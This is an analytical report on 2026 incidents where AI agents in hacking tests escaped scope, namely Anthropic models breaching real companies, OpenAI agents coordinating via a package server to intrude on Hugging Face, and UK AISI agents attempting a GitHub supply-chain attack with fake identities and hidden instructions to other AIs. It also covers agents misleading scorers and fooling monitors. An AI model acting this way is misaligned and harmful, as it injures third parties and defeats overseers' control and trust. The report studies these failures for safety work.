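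The model then scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed the organizers had set up the systems near its original target for other contestants, but those systems belonged to unrelated organizations. One company's application had a debugging page that revealed credentials, and a flaw that let outsiders insert their own instructions into database queries. The model used both to get in, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely. It stopped attacking after it recognized the name of a real company. Anthropic first wrote in September that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, but corrected this to one.

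### A fourth incident and a broken exit

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The task was now impossible, so the model tried to end it, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test harness.

The model tried to give up seven more times. In between, it kept looking for the flag and got into an outside organization's machine. It found a password in a file there, used it to gain administrator access, and read one person's personal information before its budget ran out.

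A broken exit command would have done no harm if the target had worked or the environment had been offline. Anthropic tested how much a working exit would help by restarting the research model from the point where the target had shut down, with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time.

The Opus 4.6 version got online by the same route that the research model used months later. Irregular could have closed that route before then if someone had read the January log at the time. But nobody was watching closely enough, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

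### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that it was attacking a real system, but it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 nearly recognized that its internet access was real before it published anything. It wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clocks showed the year 2026. Of the three models, only the research model stopped.

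In July, Anthropic saw this as consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautioned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of the three had only one run each.

Anthropic later restarted the research model many times from the point where it had recognized the real company. The model stopped its attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of these replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If each block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90% chance within about 400. But if a model that explains away one warning tends to explain away the next, the blocks are not independent, and the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

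Anthropic also gave several models the same transcripts, each cut off just before the original model did something harmful, and checked whether they went ahead on the next turn. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't produce a simple ranking. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, always held back from Mythos 5's plan to upload a package, while Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost never held back from attacking the research model's neighbours, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Claude Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75 to 85% of replays on each of the three transcripts. Each replay tests a single turn that continues another model's work, so the results may not predict what a model would do in a task it had started itself.

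### What the false statement explains

Anthropic's first explanation was that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The prompt said they had no internet access, and a model that trusts such a statement will tend to conclude that any website it can reach is fake. The statement would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but with an open connection it made real targets look safe to attack.

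The prompt can't justify the belief indefinitely, though. Suppose it leads a model to assign only a 1% probability to the internet being real. If the model then finds something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, that probability should rise to about 9%. Two more independent signs of the same strength should raise it to about 50% and then 91%. Mythos 5 encountered far more than three such signs, but it explained most of them as features of a very realistic simulation, so they didn't accumulate as evidence that the internet was real.

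In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which had included Anthropic's false statement.

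Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. The prompt hadn't changed, so its false statement alone can't explain the decline.

In a further experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. Only a plain statement that it was connected to a live host on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22%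 of replays.

Anthropic also looked for unstated doubts using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, but for 44 of these (19%) the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but wrongly treated its site as an authorized target because the site was reachable and had the right name. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the site, from 69% of replays to 67%. A banner prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, with the model's actions mostly limited to reading pages or data, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.6 never called its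 environment simulated, and it also treated the machines it found as part of the exercise.

A prompt that correctly described the internet connection might therefore have done little to stop Opus 4.7, but a clear limit on its targets probably would have stopped it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and makes the claim false.

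However, instructions can become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of its permitted targets came last in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a limit stated only in the first message might have had little effect by the end.

A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was shown the model's reasoning, compared with about half when shown the actions alone.

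### Counting the runs that could have gone wrong

The July review covered 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic chose because it believed a model could have obtained internet access in them. Six of the runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to break-ins. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had an open connection, in how many the model found it, or in how many the model was stuck, so the break-in rate under those conditions can't be calculated.

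The break-in rate depends on how many runs had both an open connection and a model that couldn't solve its task as intended. Six break-ins would be a rate of 1% if there were 600 such runs, and 10% if there were 60. Four of the six runs with break-ins came from the same test and hit the same company, so the six are weaker evidence than six separate cases would be. The rate for that test alone could be high, depending on how many times Anthropic ran it.

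The first review was also incomplete because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs with internet access. That set included the January incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The resulting rate of seven in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million, is almost useless as a measure of risk because most of those runs presumably had no comparable opportunity for an incident.

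A count of break-ins leaves out any run in which a model found the connection and left it alone, or tried to get into an outside system and failed. In a separate check of its own recent tests, Anthropic found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. Those uses also activated dormant flaws, but they aren't among the seven.

Simulations give a better idea of what models do when they are stuck. Anthropic gave models capture-the-flag tasks on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It measured how often they took severely harmful actions, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.

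These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary tests, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that called the environment fake were also right this time. Still, the gap between 1 in 23,500 and 82% shows how much the rate depends on which runs the denominator includes.

The incidents are limited evidence that obstruction causes this behaviour, because Anthropic had no comparison group of solvable tasks with an open connection. Opus 4.7, the research model and the Opus 4.6 version all turned to outside systems after they failed to break into their intended targets or lost them. But Mythos 5 reached the internet and chose its plan within its first 70 actions, so a long period of failure can't explain why it went outside. Obstacles did make its later search longer and more reckless.

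### Other companies' tests and METR's investigation

Soon afterwards, on August 5, Meta announced that one of its models had also hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the internet access to a mistake by its testing partner, which TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) identifies as Irregular. The case suggests that the behaviour is not peculiar to Claude, but it isn't fully independent of Anthropic's incidents, because one testing company can expose several developers' models to the same kind of mistake.

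A case involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, is less similar because the model reportedly escaped its sandbox rather than using a connection that was already open. In The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the US company Frontier Security, not Moonshot, reports that the model escaped from a British government testing sandbox.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, also checked its own tests. It wrote on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

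METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. This investigation is separate from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review that relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. For the investigation, METR has access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It could use those transcripts to try to count the runs in which a model found the open connection and did nothing with it.

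## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

Anthropic's models got online through a connection that was already open. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection during a set of hacking tests in July 2026, but they got online through a server that supplied them with software. Within a week, about 700 agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

The case is well documented, though mostly with the help of the companies involved. OpenAI's report traces it back to April. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found on METR's behalf during six days at OpenAI, where they studied the logs and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as it looked before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

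OpenAI set the period that METR could study and supplied the data. According to Fortune (2026), it also contributed to Hugging Face's later, more detailed account. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of it. They can't rule out that it misled them.

### A test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, built its 898 tasks from real flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each task works as follows:

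1. The agent gets a program's source code, a description of one flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw.
2. It tries to develop that input into an attack that lets it run its own code on a separate target.
3. If it succeeds, it can read a flag that is otherwise out of reach, and it submits the flag.
4. A judge model reads the log to check that the agent used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

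Many of these flaws come from fuzzing. Getting control of a program is much harder than making it misbehave, and is impossible with some flaws. Wang and colleagues don't have a working attack for every task and acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues attribute to them an estimate of 30 to 40%.

Even in the original experiments, agents often exploited flaws other than the one they were assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags this way, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 69 of its 226. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for entirely new ones. This did no harm because the agents were attacking the test's own targets, but it shows how they reacted when the intended route seemed closed.

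When OpenAI ran the test in July, it turned off the filters its products use to block hacking. It told the agents to use only the assigned flaw. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The server that every agent could reach

OpenAI kept the agents' sandboxes off the internet, but the agents still needed to install software packages. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, to download packages for them. The server was reachable from the sandboxes and could itself reach the internet, so it connected two networks that were supposed to stay separate.

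Many agents shared credentials for the server, and the server didn't hide one user's activity from another. Neither would have mattered if the agents had only installed packages.

### Blocked tasks in May and a compromised server in June

On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the files. This failed, but the attempt left a file on the server.

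Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that some other agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, turning the server into a message board. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the shared credentials already let them write files.

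Also on May 13, an agent that needed the same protein file searched for it on Hugging Face. It used a Hugging Face user's access token (a kind of password for programs), which was already public.

An instruction to hack may explain the o1-preview case. But neither the spreadsheet nor the protein file had anything to do with hacking, so such an instruction can't explain why these agents tried to misuse a package server or log in with a stranger's token.

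By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a second, previously unknown flaw that let them turn the shared credentials into administrator credentials. They could then run their own commands on the server.

### Three missed warnings

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this before July 8:

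- **Around May 26:** A team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** The agents had sent the server so much traffic that it stopped working. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the server, stopped giving new runs the shared credentials and blocked the flaw.

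OpenAI let its hacking tests resume on July 7. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

The repairs closed one route but left the agents with the same reasons to look for another. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and about 47 hours later agents reached the public internet again through a different flaw. They may also have had practice at probing, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was running, and such training had rewarded it.

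### From internet access to Hugging Face

Late on July 8, an agent started what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output that the assigned flaw affected. It had also noticed other agents' traffic on the package server, so it created a folder there and used the folder's name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

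The attack on Hugging Face developed over the next few days:

1. On July 9, agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online to run CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. The program did not require a login, and it gave the agents a computer outside OpenAI.
2. On July 10, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.
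3. Early on July 11, the same agent found that a specially made dataset could cause Hugging Face's servers to return their own files. These files contained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems.
4. That afternoon, another agent used a different flaw in the dataset-processing system to run commands on one of the servers.
5. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that work together.

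Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on Saturday, July 11. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

This was an incident because it affected Hugging Face, a Modal customer and the owners of the stolen credentials. The damage to Hugging Face's users seems to have been limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which appeared connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

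At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The attack slowed, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. If the coordinators had kept running, the attack might well have gone further.

### Detection, and a second break-in at OpenAI

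Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When the company disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI received its own alert on July 19, because agents were now breaking into its research systems. In one test, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. With these, they could make themselves administrators again without finding a new flaw.

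On the same day, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to get from the package server's container to the machine running it, and from there into other systems. They read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and set up connections that may have exposed part of the research network to the internet. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

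On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems, which showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this the next day.

The abandoned key is an example of how exploiting one flaw can create another. It went unused until new agents came across it and used it to gain access that earlier agents had needed an unknown software flaw to get. Similarly, Anthropic's models found accounts that other AI instances had apparently left in a real company's database. To end an incident, investigators therefore have to find what the agents left behind as well as the flaws they used.

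### Misconfigurations and unknown software flaws

The agents used both kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | Kind | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials for OpenAI's package server | Misconfiguration | The message board in May and a first step towards administrator access in June |
| Server activity visible to every agent | Misconfiguration | The message board in July |
| Credentials that people had left in public | Misconfiguration | Hugging Face accounts and storage outside OpenAI |
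| A Modal customer's program without a login | Misconfiguration | A computer outside OpenAI |
| Flaws in the package server's software | Unknown vulnerability | Internet access and administrator access |
| Flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets | Unknown vulnerability | Secret files, then control of servers |

The first two count as misconfigurations because OpenAI believed that the agents were isolated from one another, and they were not. This is debatable, since OpenAI deliberately gave agents shared credentials, and Artifactory isn't specifically designed to stop users from communicating.

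The agents needed both public credentials and a software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The credentials let them upload datasets as ordinary users, and the flaw let them use an uploaded dataset to reach the servers. The flaw would have been harder to exploit without the credentials, since the agents also tried to create their own Hugging Face accounts and OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded. In June, agents gained administrator access through a flaw that let them upgrade credentials OpenAI had handed out.

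Fixing the misconfigurations would have closed several routes, but perhaps not all. The agents already had internet access through the package server when they found the Modal customer's program, which was more convenient. If that program had required a login, they might have kept using the server or found another computer. An agent that searches widely can often replace a missing step, so nobody can be sure that fixing any one weakness would have prevented the intrusion.

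OpenAI could not have patched flaws that nobody knew about, but it could have limited what an agent could reach by exploiting them. Its network controls blocked direct connections from the sandboxes, although agents could get around those controls through the package server. At Hugging Face, a server that processed datasets from strangers held credentials that gave access to other systems. Willison cites the software developer Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business is running other people's models and code.

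Willison (2026) also quotes the lesson Hugging Face drew from the attack: "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Human attackers could have found the same flaws, but the agents had time to try more combinations of them and could replace a failed route faster.

### Evidence that blocked agents did the searching

OpenAI reviewed many attempts at ExploitGym and found 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

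This is much better evidence for the effect of obstruction than Anthropic's incidents, which had no comparison group. But part of the difference may come from blocked agents having more time to find the message board, since they can continue until their budget runs out, while an agent that solves its task stops. Both explanations fit the prediction that more search activates more flaws, but the explanation based on time doesn't require blocked agents to search differently.

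"Unsolved" and "impossible" also differ slightly in meaning. If 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, that would be 269 to 359 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved. The grading may explain the gap. OpenAI didn't use the judge model that checks for the assigned flaw, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag through another flaw. Some of the 198 may also be possible but too hard for current models, though this makes little difference to an agent that has run out of ideas.

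OpenAI's second piece of evidence comes from giving agents different reasoning limits, some far above what its products allow. Agents with higher limits were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the message board. OpenAI set the limits itself, so agents can't have ended up with high ones merely because they were struggling. But it doesn't say that it spread the limits evenly across models and tasks, so the comparison falls short of an experiment.

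A higher limit could also have an effect just by allowing more actions, even if the agent never becomes bolder. But OpenAI says that agents often turned to less acceptable methods as they went on. To separate this change in behavior from the effect of more actions, OpenAI would have to report the rate of probing per action early and late in runs.

Being blocked did not usually lead an agent to join the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 on the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 and 22% of them had unsolved tasks, 4,400 agents would have been blocked. Even if all the participants were blocked agents, more than 70% of the blocked agents would never have joined. The share would be higher if OpenAI launched more agents.

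An agent was unlikely to reach the board, but of 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Most of these agents had found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% is a poor guide to what an average agent would have done with the same stolen credentials.

Most of the attacking agents ran on the research model, but this doesn't show that it was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two would require knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model and how long they ran, which OpenAI hasn't published.

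OpenAI calls the intrusion an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The full attack was unusual, but agents misused the package server repeatedly in May, June and July, on tasks as different as spreadsheets and hacking. They built a second message board within days of losing the first, and agents running on another internal model then compromised the server again on July 19. Impossible tasks are common in large training runs, so similar combinations seem likely to recur wherever agents share a server like this one.

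### How one agent's find could serve hundreds

An attack path with several steps is hard for an agent to complete alone, because it has to find every step itself. The message board removed this requirement. Suppose a path needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any given one. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.07%. If they share everything they find, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the chance that the group completes the path is about 99.7%.

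These figures are invented and depend on discoveries being independent, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same model. If the agents all overlook the same step, sharing their discoveries won't help. But the example shows why a group can complete a path that almost no single agent could.

The message board gave the agents a shared collection of partial successes. An agent that arrived on July 11 could start with working credentials and a tested method instead of repeating the two days of searching that had produced them. The fuzzer AFL benefits from a similar effect when it saves any input that reaches new code and builds on it later.

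The course of the attack fits this explanation. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before an agent discovered that a dataset could expose Hugging Face's files. After another agent repeated the trick and posted it, participation rose to over 90%. Agents also shared findings across models. One GPT-5.6 agent used a credential from the board to read protected data, and another reproduced a method for running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so neither had to find the way in on its own.

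The agents organized this work among themselves. One long-running agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in all. They set up mailboxes and agreed on ways to put an action on hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign messages cryptographically.

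Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results might help other agents. A lone agent would have had no reason to do this, since it would stop running before it could use what it learned.

Wijk and colleagues can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The clearest benefit came from passing on credentials and working methods. But agents also built elaborate theories about why their containers kept restarting, and some confident predictions were wrong. One agent asked for objections to a risky plan and waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. The researchers also worry that GPT-5.6 Sol made the agents look more impressive than they were.

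Agents could also restrain one another through messages, though they seldom did. One agent found email credentials on the captured Modal computer and asked the others whether it should write to a researcher to request a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. Neither appears to have questioned the break-in that had given them the credentials.

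### Solutions or the scorer

OpenAI believes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Hugging Face reached much the same conclusion from its own logs, and in the passage Schneier quotes, it describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to "steal the test solutions". Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

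Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without using the assigned flaws. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the judge model it describes to reject these flags. OpenAI had not turned the judge on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they went looking for clues about the judge.

The agents' written reasoning also suggests this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI reviewer classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly aimed to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly aimed to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Nearly all had both aims to some degree. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap because a record of another agent's attempt could reveal a solution, a clue about the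 scorer or both.

Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, but this can't show which motive they had, because an agent with either motive would have taken files about ExploitGym and CyberGym. The motive may also have changed. On July 8, agents were asking one another for public material about their tests, and the large projects aimed at the scorer came later. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence for the days of the attack, because they could read what the agents wrote as they joined it.

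Agents also tried to mislead the scorer about how they got their flags, and in small tests of this kind they altered parts of about 7% of the logs METR reviewed.

Many agents had only a vague idea of what they would find at Hugging Face. The AI reviewer saw signs of opportunistic exploration in 44 of the 100 agents, and a general interest in credentials or shared infrastructure in 66. One coordinator hoped Hugging Face was hosting the test's target programs, and seems to have lost interest when the other agents found no connection.

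Anthropic's models had often reasoned that real targets were part of an exercise, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided the attack on Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. A search of all the logs found no more than six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

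If the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the attack had no natural end, whereas an agent looking for a solution can stop once it finds one. OpenAI ran the scoring on its own systems, so nothing on Hugging Face's servers was likely to prove that the judge was switched off. Each new set of credentials gave the agents more places to search without answering their question.

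## Out-of-scope actions in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a package server to get online. Later in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that tests advanced AI models, ran hacking tests in which it gave agents internet access. Some agents used this access to target real people. AISI had not expected this, even though it had just published a study showing that models often broke the rules of its tests.

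### How AISI counted cheating

AISI published its study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, on July 21, 2026. It concerns capture-the-flag tasks, each with a defined scope and rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope or breaks a rule, and if the model uses it to reach its goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. Attacking the computer that runs the test therefore counts as cheating, but exploiting a weakness in the target does not. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so it also covers honest misunderstandings.

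The five models AISI names (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview) all tried to cheat at least some of the time, though nobody had prompted them to. They often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. Some tried more than one method in a single run.

AISI shows each model's rate in a chart, but its text gives neither the rates nor the number of runs.

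To find the cheating, AISI had a language model read the full log of each run, including the tested model's reasoning. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many cases it missed among those people had found by hand. AISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

This holds only if false alarms are rare. Suppose models cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the 900 honest runs. It would report 98 cases, close to the true 100. If it flagged 5% of the honest runs, it would report 125. AISI's text gives no rate for missed cases or false alarms.

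The rates also include failed attempts, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's much lower rates for successful cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

Asking the models what they had done was a poor substitute for monitoring them. They didn't consistently admit to out-of-scope attempts, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

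### The missing trend with capability

More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the rate depends substantially on how developers train their models, including how they train them to respect limits. If so, developers may be able to lower the rate through training instead of relying only on stronger containment. The audit by Luo and colleagues also suggests that training matters, since violations on one benchmark fell sharply between two versions of Claude Fable.

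Five models are too few to rule out a trend, though, and an overall rate can hide one. Suppose a weaker model gets stuck in 60% of runs and cheats in 15% of those, while a stronger model gets stuck in 30% and cheats in 30% of those. Both would cheat in 9% of runs, although the stronger model is twice as likely to cheat when stuck. To show whether this is happening, AISI would have to report separate rates for runs in which the model could and couldn't find the intended solution.

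Cheating could also become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant. AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage when they succeed.

### An impossible task and an attack on AISI's own systems

In one of these tests, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat. Eventually it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet and used that code to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked no information.

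AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded if its infrastructure had been less secure. In the o1-preview case, the target was also unavailable, and the model found a way in. Both models searched beyond their unavailable targets, so the difference in outcome may have depended mostly on what they found.

AISI's sandbox was meant to keep the model away from other internal systems, but the model approached them from the outside, as any attacker on the internet could. A sandbox can't prevent this if it lets the agent run code elsewhere.

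### The incident of July 25 to 28

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) a few days after the study came out. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
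|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs for Mythos 5. That is a rate of 21%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that their true rate is zero. If they all shared a true rate of 6%, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no cases.

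The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. One agent also left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI's agents had done something similar, but on a private package server.

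AISI noticed the activity on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the activity had begun on July 25, and AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring built to watch these tests as they ran. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

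### How people stopped the malicious code

The most serious attempt was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software that they trust. It went roughly as follows:

1. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It settled on an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test.
2. It researched the people who maintained the project and submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The change was malicious.
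3. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change.
4. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The maintainer refused the change. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code, but a bystander seems to have helped. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* cites a Reuters report that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer that the pull request would install malware. The agent then used a fake account to try to discredit the student. The whole effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

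The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. It planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to read and follow. A project that let an AI assistant review contributions might therefore have been easier to attack than one with a sceptical human reviewer. In another instance, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

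AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it had to notify the people involved and work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Whether a containment flaw is necessary

The agents reached the internet through a connection that AISI had opened so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Agents can therefore take out-of-scope actions on the internet without a flaw in containment.

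AISI was still mistaken in expecting the agents to use the connection only for tools, and it did not foresee that they would use it against real people. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But the network was set up exactly as AISI intended, so it is hard to call the open connection a misconfiguration. If every wrong expectation about an agent counted as a misconfiguration, the claim that agents turn misconfigurations into incidents would be true by definition.

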